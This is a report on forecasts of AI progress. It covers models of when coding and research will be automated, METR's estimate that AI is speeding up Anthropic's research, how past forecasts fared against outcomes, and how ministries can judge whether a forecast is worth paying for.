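The model starts with projections of computing power and research staff. At each level of effective compute, it estimates how much programming AI can do and how good the AI's "research taste" is, its skill at choosing which experiments to run. Faster programming and better choices speed up algorithmic progress, which raises effective compute. The team runs the model many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs from ranges that a forecaster has chosen. The results give a probability distribution for the date of each milestone.

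AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. Much of the difference arose because the new model assumed less AI speedup of research before that point than the earlier one had.

The Automated Coder's arrival date depends most on how much effective compute it needs. The team originally derived this from METR's time horizons, by guessing the length of task an Automated Coder must be able to complete and projecting when models would reach it. The projection depended heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon would be easier than the last. When one user of the model's website assumed that it would not, the Automated Coder did not arrive until 2042.

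### From time horizons to coding speed-up

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Because METR had revised its tests and new models had kept to the fast trend of the previous two years, the forecasters cut their estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland).

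Kokotajlo also lowered his guess about the 80% time horizon required for the Automated Coder milestone, from three years to one, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which impressed him. This removes 1.6 doublings from his forecast, or about six months at his new pace. A sizeable part of his revision therefore came from judgment about a threshold that nobody can measure.

By August the team considered this a serious weakness. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) noted that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. It added two other ways to estimate the compute an Automated Coder needs, one based on coding speed-up and the other on revenue.

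Coding speed-up, or "uplift", is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the team projects the quantity (uplift − 1). Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that (uplift − 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The number of months required is

5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 21

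which leads from August 2026 to May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which guesses matter:

| Change | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | September 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |

Raising the threshold by 60% adds only four months, which supports the team's preference for uplift over time horizons. But uncertainty about today's uplift moves the date by 20 months. A survey of Anthropic staff in April 2026 found an average uplift of 4, while a METR study of developers found 1.04 to 1.2.

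Developer trials and staff surveys both measure AI's speed-up poorly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that newer models do speed up developers, but that its trial method had become unreliable. Developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, since they might have to work without it, and this probably made the measured effect too small. Staff surveys probably overstate it. METR (2026), in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, considered an earlier staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to judge their own speed-up. A constant exaggeration would affect the doubling time less than the level, but staff may have become more enthusiastic as the models improved.

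For the revenue method, the AI Futures Project fitted a curve linking the leading AI company's revenue to the capability of its models. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Customers' spending is harder to game than a test score, but revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how many chips a company reserves for customers. The forecasters also had to guess how much revenue the leading company would have when its models reached the level of an Automated Coder.

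All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. His August median was November 2027, against January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The three forecasters agreed much more closely about the near future. Each gave at least a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027, although Lifland's range extended to 2070. These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't account for a government slowing it down.

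### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders had little more than surveys and public test scores for judging how much AI was accelerating research. Scores jumped that spring, and in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Todd considered several explanations, including a larger model and a general improvement in agentic skills. He doubted that AI had made Anthropic's researchers three times as productive.

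METR then got access to Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the eleven-week investigation, for which METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

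Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, followed by a return to the old rate of progress. With the unreleased models included, the faster rate continues. But when METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

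An acceleration could have causes other than AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this estimate, and METR quotes the company's explanation that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers are also very uncertain.

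A small difference in this estimate can have practical consequences. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is reached when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

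### How much faster must the researchers be?

Doubling the overall pace of progress requires much more than doubling the researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Suppose that chips and software each used to supply half of the growth in effective compute, and that growth in chips has not changed. For the total to double, software must improve three times as fast:

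½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

Software progress in turn depends on labour and on chips for experiments. If both matter equally and only labour has increased, labour must rise by the square of the required speed-up, so a threefold speed-up needs nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for software improving two to three times as fast, which needs four to nine times as much. She raises this to about ten because ideas have become harder to find since the acceleration began. Anthropic staff informally report twelve.

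Tadepalli disputes the assumption that only labour increased. A company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. METR's comparison of *training* compute would not capture that increase. In his formula, tripling software progress through labour alone takes about seven times as much labour. If research compute also triples, three times as much labour is enough, and labour accounts for only 55% of the gain. Some of the extra labour may also come from hiring, and he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

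The dispute is partly about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic added the chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, progress would have accelerated less without AI, even though the chips caused part of the acceleration. Regulators still need to separate the effect of chips from the effect of AI, because if Tadepalli is right, limiting the chips that companies use for experiments would slow progress more than Cotra's calculation implies.

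Direct tests of AI's research ability have given mixed results. According to the AI Futures Project, early results from P-Zero Research showed Claude Opus 5 matching human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. AI can therefore speed up researchers a great deal without being able to replace them. However, Epoch AI's test covers only one invention, and companies have stronger unreleased models.

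### Google DeepMind's account

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up of its own progress from AI, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report from October. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) describes the evidence for this finding. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the production code. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

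In late November, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). His remark included no rate of progress to compare with October's index.

Both statements can be true. Suppose ideas are getting harder to find, so a lab needs 30% more research effort each year to keep progress steady, and hiring adds only 10%. If AI supplies the rest, it is a major factor in the lab's gains, yet the index rises no faster than before. Kavukcuoglu may also have been thinking of newer models, or trying to impress customers.

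DeepMind's steady index doesn't refute METR's finding, because the companies use different indices and may be at different stages of automation. METR examined a company's data as an outside body, while Google reported on itself, but neither company has published enough for others to repeat the analysis. Anyone forecasting the whole industry should hesitate to apply Anthropic's rate to every lab.

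### The November revision

In November, Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a twofold acceleration is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of an AI speed-up that large by November.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
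|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is for a more demanding milestone, so the November change was larger than the difference in dates. In under three months, Lifland went from expecting automated coding in 2030 to expecting automated research in 2027. The team also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

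The team reached these dates by combining several simple projections with results from its model. It used only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | late 2027 |
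| Extend the growth in speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Filter the AI Futures Model | February 2027 |

The filter is the least convincing of these. It treats 1.7 as known, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3. In that case AI's contribution would be about 1.2, leaving much less to explain in the August model. Filtering also assumes the model was sound and only its inputs were wrong. If its structure is wrong, the histories that pass the filter may match November's figure for the wrong reasons and be a poor guide to 2027. When the team also required the AI speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. Lifland and colleagues examined why their model had failed but said they could not reach strong conclusions.

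The simple projections agree more closely with one another, but most of them rely on Anthropic's data or its employees' impressions, so an error at the company could affect most of them at once.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reached a more cautious view from the same evidence. He now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, because AI is already better at it than he had thought and is improving faster. He changed his estimate of a subsequent intelligence explosion only moderately. METR's finding suggests that better AI adds much more labour to the feedback equation than he had assumed. It also rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of chips would cancel the benefit, but a shortage could still slow progress later. He thinks whether an explosion follows "could go either way". Even without one, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times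 as fast.

### Criticisms and replies

Only a few people produce these forecasts. Three forecasters chose the inputs for the August update, and many of the inputs were guesses. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to challenge such models' assumptions, publish how much the results change with each input, and compare predictions with outcomes, as researchers do with climate and economic models.

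The AI Futures Project has answered some of this. Its website lets anyone change the inputs, and the team publishes its reasons for each revision. Lifland sets his own forecasts later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He did the same with the model behind *AI 2027*, which gave December 2028 for a milestone similar to the Automated Coder. His own median was 2030, and by August he considered that the better estimate. Halstead cut the newer model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% because the model seemed too confident.

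The methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue give similar dates, but the same people guessed the inputs to all three. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had each set up one method without seeing the others' dates. The team concedes that it may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed its existing views, though its members tried not to look at the results before choosing.

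Events may not clearly show whether the forecasts were right. The milestones depend on what a company *would rather* do, and no company is likely to fire all its researchers to find out. The November forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the forecasters advocate one. If governments or companies do slow down and 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the forecasters' track record would not show whether they had been right about the technology.

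## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

For decades, people who predicted human-level AI mostly expected it too soon. In the past five years, forecasters have more often underestimated what AI systems would be able to do within a year or two. A ministry that relies on forecasts needs to know which quantities forecasters misjudged, by how much, and who made the smallest errors.

### The record up to 2022

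In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them from the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts, and both resembled the dates in predictions that had already failed. Every prediction whose date had passed was too early, because human-level AI did not exist in 2012. The review gave little reason to prefer a date because an expert had named it, though it couldn't show whether the experts would eventually be right.

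Experts did better on narrower questions. In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 researchers about 32 specific milestones as well as human-level AI. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events about six years later and judged that, overall, they had got the pace "just right". By then, language models were writing high-school essays, but no AI system had mastered folding laundry or the video game Angry Birds. An overall verdict can hide large errors that cancel out, so an agency worried about one particular ability can't rely much on it.

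Open Philanthropy analysed a Metaculus tournament on AI progress that offered prize money, and found that benchmark scores had risen faster than the forecasters expected, while computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators had risen more slowly. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to predict the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, as of June 2022. Forecasters expected about 13%, and the actual score was 50%.

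### Four AI questions from the 2022 tournament

The XPT had 172 questions, and 38 of them had known outcomes by the middle of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
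| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question about AI progress. But across all 38 questions in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the tournament's most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

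The superforecasters expected less technological change than the experts in both climate and AI, which seems to have made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on climate but less accurate on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity, for example, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

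Forecasters who judge AI very differently can therefore get almost the same overall score. Suppose 34 of 38 questions ask about changes that don't happen, and four ask about AI advances that do. A sceptic gives each of the 34 a 2% chance and each of the four a 10% chance. Someone who expects more change everywhere gives them 17% and 25%. Their Brier scores are 0.086 and 0.085. A ministry that cares only about AI should prefer the second person, but it would have to score the AI questions separately to identify her.

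Members of the public did much worse than either group. Although the sample was well educated, its score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, which would put it at about the third percentile of the tournament. But individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have beaten the no-change rule, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no sign that it beat the trend rule.

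### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). OpenAI announced its o3 model during that period, so only some respondents knew about a large jump in scores.

The respondents were an unusual group, whom AI Digest had found mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. If people who expect fast progress usually exaggerate how fast it will be, this group's forecasts should have been far too high.

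| Benchmark | Best score before the forecasts | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% (72% with o3) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 41% |

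The forecasts were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The misses on SWE-bench and Cybench look larger in log-odds. Cybench scores improved almost twice as much as the respondents expected, while SWE-bench scores, measured from o3's result, improved about half as much as they expected.

Epoch AI read the respondents' few dozen written explanations. On Cybench, some had relied on a feeling that the test was hard instead of extrapolating from past scores. Many also thought that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these might attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench, respondents argued that companies were training their models specifically for the test and that scores tend to rise quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI found these arguments reasonable and couldn't explain why scores had stopped at 81%.

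Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for computer security, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of those medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are far too few to judge forecasting skill. The low figure for weapons was the serious miss, because a higher forecast would have been more useful to a government preparing for this risk. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help with such a weapon, and by the end of the year OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seemed to meet that standard.

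The largest error was in the forecast of combined annualised revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI portion dated from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so stale data explains about 40% of the miss. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year.

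### What the standing panel missed in 2026

In its monthly surveys, LEAP asked its panel to forecast several quantities that are now known. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and in his October 2026 review he compares its forecasts and his own with what happened.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
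| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score, on competitive programming | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

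Every forecast in the table was too low. Todd's forecasts on the two benchmarks were higher than most, so the typical panellist did worse than he did. The typical panellist did better on time horizons, forecasting six hours by the end of 2026, which Todd considered on track in October. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

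Even the superforecasters who expected the most progress underestimated how quickly AI would improve at programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the quarter with the highest forecasts expected a score of at least 60% on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030.

These errors are most useful to a planner when measured in time. The three-hour horizon came eight months earlier than forecast, and the revenue figure at least five months earlier. A testing unit with a two-year lead time could cope with errors of that size if it had left some margin. The FrontierMath score came more than three years early, which exceeds the unit's entire lead time by more than a year.

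AI Digest's respondents had already forecast FrontierMath accurately, which makes the later forecasts odd. By January 2025, their median forecast for the end of that year was 40%. Seven months later, with better models available, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less progress than he did. Expertise can't explain the difference, since the panel was chosen for it and AI Digest's respondents were mostly early in their careers. The respondents did better because they expected fast progress in a year when progress was fast.

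### Open problems in mathematics

The surveyed researchers discussed earlier gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, which turned out to be about 28 years too late. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists problems that mathematicians and AI systems resolved in 2026, including the Erdős unit distance conjecture, two versions of the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, and the Riemann hypothesis.

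A researcher whose median was 2054 could still have thought success possible in 2026. If she considered it equally likely in every year until it happened, her median implies about a 4% chance by September 2026. LEAP's forecast was somewhat better. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters a similar question, which also counted cases in which AI gave substantial help. The panel gave a 60% chance by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). On the same assumption, that is about 6% for the first year. Todd's own estimate was 7% by December 2027.

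One success would have been compatible with a 5% forecast, but several famous problems were solved within months, along with hundreds of lesser ones. Mathematicians were as surprised as the forecasters. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected their responses to the solutions that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Tim Santens had thought one of the results "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer saw that OpenAI's system had used a trick of his own on two problems that he thought could hardly be more different. The trick replaces one kind of geometrical object with another from a different branch of mathematics.

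Sauer's example may help explain why the forecasts failed. Todd had expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new insight. If a system can find the right existing trick among thousands of papers and apply it where nobody has tried, it may solve many open problems without inventing much. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative, so he might not agree that they involved little invention. Either way, FrontierMath was a better guide to AI's ability in research mathematics than most forecasters had supposed.

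### Grading *AI 2027* and Biological Anchors

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made dated predictions that its authors could later check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measured how fast events moved compared with the scenario. For example, the scenario predicted that AI company valuations would reach $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that level in October, after six months, which is a third of the predicted pace.

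Some other predictions did better. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, although probably no company had trained a much larger model than GPT-4.5. But scores on SWE-bench Verified, which were predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, reached only 74.5%. The 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as the forecasters had meant to predict, but only 0.66 times as fast as their published chart showed, because the chart contained an error.

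In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figure was 65%, which they calculated by averaging by category. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, and counting each prediction equally gives a higher figure, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. With more data, the two raised their figure to about 75% in July, and Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90% in August.

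In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 49 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 90%, it would happen between March 2027 and March 2028. These dates assume that progress stays at the same percentage of the scenario's pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

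The scenario's descriptions of 2025 mostly held up. AI agents appeared and impressed people in demonstrations, and programmers began to use them heavily, but they struggled to reach a wider public. However, the scenario gave the leading company a three-to-nine-month lead over its rivals, while Lifland and Kokotajlo put the actual lead among the top American companies at no more than two months.

Progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace is a good result, since its writers presented it as faster than they really expected. Events may now be ahead of the scenario on the point most important to its story, how much AI accelerates research. Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that this acceleration had already reached the level the scenario predicted for five months later. Their calculation is based on METR's estimate for Anthropic and has the same wide margin of error. The graders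 also wrote the scenario, though they published a spreadsheet of predictions and outcomes that anyone can check.

Biological Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model that compared AI training with the brain and evolution, underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. That was its one major error, according to a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Cotra's estimates of company spending and the price of computing were close. But she assumed that better algorithms would make the same amount of computing about 30% more effective each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over six years, growth of 30% multiplies effective compute by about five and growth of 200% by about 730, so the model's estimate was too low by a factor of about 150.

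Cotra took her figure for algorithmic progress mainly from one study of AlexNet, an old image-recognition system. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements on that task, while the newest systems still had many left. She said this was the input she was least sure of. An error in one uncertain input can make the output of an otherwise careful model badly wrong, and her readers would have learned more from the forecast dates for progress rates of 30%, 100% and 200% than from the median alone.

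### Forecasts that held or ran too fast

Most forecasters expected AI to have had little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and Todd notes that they were right. Public concern also rose less than enthusiasts expected. AI Digest's respondents predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. Some respondents who forecast more than 5% had expected job losses to alarm people.

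Epoch AI sees some support here for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful only at the slower rate sceptics predict. Revenue doesn't fit this pattern, because customers paid far more than even the optimists had forecast. They may be paying for help that hasn't yet shown up in national statistics, or partly for experiments they will later abandon.

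Company leaders were the main group to err on the fast side. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected it to write 90% of code by 2025.
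- Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The one hit was a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The score of one in five is low partly because the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions it can find, which tend to be extreme, and counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a miss. Todd judges the leaders more favourably, finding that the things they expected within six months mostly took between six and 18 months. In early 2026, heads of companies said that AGI was one to four years away. If it also took up to three times as long as forecast, it would arrive after one to 12 years. Nobody knows whether Todd's rule applies here, because it comes from much shorter forecasts.

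Other published scorecards show mixed results. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded the main claims of an influential 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It judged three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong claim was that freely downloadable models would fade away. They have stayed within months of the leading closed models. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions for the coming year. Of 69 made since 2018, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 did not. The predictions had no probabilities attached, so readers can't tell whether this is a good record. A 48% hit rate would be excellent if its authors had thought each event had an even chance, but poor if they had thought each was nearly certain.

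### What the better forecasters had in common

Extending the recent trend would have prevented many of the errors. In the XPT, individual forecasters were less accurate than a rule that only extended the trend, and the people whose Cybench forecasts were wrong had often ignored its trend. Todd explains his early errors in a similar way. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old one and the new one. He also thought in percentage points when he should have used log-odds. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both habits, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

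But a forecaster who follows the trend must still choose where to start measuring it. Suppose that at the end of 2025, when the best FrontierMath score was 41%, she forecast the September 2026 score by assuming that its log-odds would keep rising at the past year's rate. Measuring that rate from the 2% that models scored before o3 gives a forecast of 91%. Measuring it from the 24% that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024 gives 55%. The actual score was 94%, close to the first forecast, but she could have defended either starting point. Extrapolation also fails when growth speeds up. AI Digest's respondents often assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, as it had before, and so underestimated it in a year when it grew almost fivefold.

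The evidence that technical knowledge improves forecasts is mixed. Domain experts beat superforecasters on all four of the XPT's AI questions, and Todd ranks the LEAP experts above the superforecasters. Sempere quotes a review of past futurists by Dan Luu, an engineer, who found that the relatively accurate ones knew their subjects deeply and had learned from earlier mistakes. The poor ones applied a few big ideas, such as the importance of Moore's law, to everything. But the researchers who gave 2054 for mathematics had all published at leading AI conferences. Epoch AI also mentions a study in which biology experts, like superforecasters, drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with dangerous biology. Knowing how a field works today may not help forecasters much if they haven't followed how quickly AI models are improving at it.

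Luck is hard to rule out because most of these questions depend on how fast language models improve. In the XPT, the experts gave the four AI outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, the ratios would multiply, and the results would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. If all four measured only language model progress, they count as one observation, and the results favour the experts by about 3 to 1. That is some evidence for the experts' view, but a few years of slow progress could reverse it.

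A ministry can't settle the argument about AGI or extinction by asking which side forecast last year's benchmarks more accurately, because two studies found little or no link between accuracy and such views. Within AI Digest's sample, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others but were no more accurate. In the XPT, accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with a person's estimates of long-term risks.

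### Are cautious forecasters rewarded for predicting no change?

Sempere's example of a rare catastrophe showed how a forecaster can keep an excellent record by always predicting no change. He adds that technology as a whole has changed rather slowly in recent decades, so the forecasters who rose to the top in that period may have habits suited to slow change. The XPT results fit this objection well. The no-change rule matched or beat individual forecasters, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The superforecasters did worst where change was fastest.

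The objection applies to how organisers choose questions as much as to the forecasters. A tournament that mostly covers subjects where little changes will select people who are good at forecasting those subjects. Superforecasters also differ from one another. Sempere's own group, Samotsvety, also has a strong forecasting record, but it expected more change from AI than the superforecasters in the XPT did. An organiser who picked a different set of proven forecasters might have reported a much smaller gap between forecasters and experts.

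Cautious forecasts were correct about hydrogen, carbon capture, economic growth and public opinion, and a forecaster who doubled all her probabilities after the surprises of 2025 and 2026 would do worse on questions like those. The selection effect can also favor people who expect rapid progress. After two fast years, the people with the best records on AI include many who would have predicted rapid progress whatever the evidence. If a chip shortage or a new law slowed progress, they could look as slow to adapt as the superforecasters do now.

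The next group of XPT questions closes in 2030. Domain experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, both groups will have been badly wrong. If he doesn't, their scores on the question will differ by less than 0.01.

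## How forecasts enter strategic decisions

A forecast is valuable to a ministry only if it changes what the ministry does, so a rough forecast can be more useful than an accurate one. The value of a forecast therefore depends on what the ministry can do, how much that costs and how long it takes.

### When a forecast is worth paying for

Suppose that preparing for a dangerous AI ability costs a ministry 10, and that being unprepared when it arrives costs 100. If p is the chance of arrival, not preparing costs 100p on average, so preparing is worthwhile once p exceeds 10%. A new forecast that moves the ministry's estimate from 8% to 12% therefore changes its decision, while a much larger move from 30% to 50% does not, because the ministry would have prepared anyway.

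At 30%, the ministry prepares and pays 10. If it could know in advance whether the ability would arrive, it would pay 10 in 30% of cases and nothing in the rest, or 3 on average. Perfect foresight is therefore worth 7, and no real forecast can be worth more. For any p, the value of perfect foresight is

min(10, 100p) − 10p

This peaks at 9 when p is 10%, where the ministry is undecided, and falls to 5 when p is 50%.

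Suppose an imperfect forecasting team will report a probability of either 15% or 45%, with equal chances. The ministry would prepare in both cases, so the report is worth nothing. If the team will instead report either 5% or 55%, again with equal chances, the ministry would skip the preparation after the low figure and face an expected loss of 5 instead of a cost of 10. This saves 5 half the time, so the report is worth 2.5. Before paying for a forecast, ministers can ask what probabilities the team might report and whether any of them would change the plan.

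Different costs move the threshold:

| Cost of preparing | Loss it prevents | Preparing pays above | Does a move from 30% to 50% matter? | Value of perfect foresight at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10% | No | 7 |
| 40 | 100 | 40% | Yes | 18 |
| 10 | 25 | 40% | Yes | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | No | 7 |

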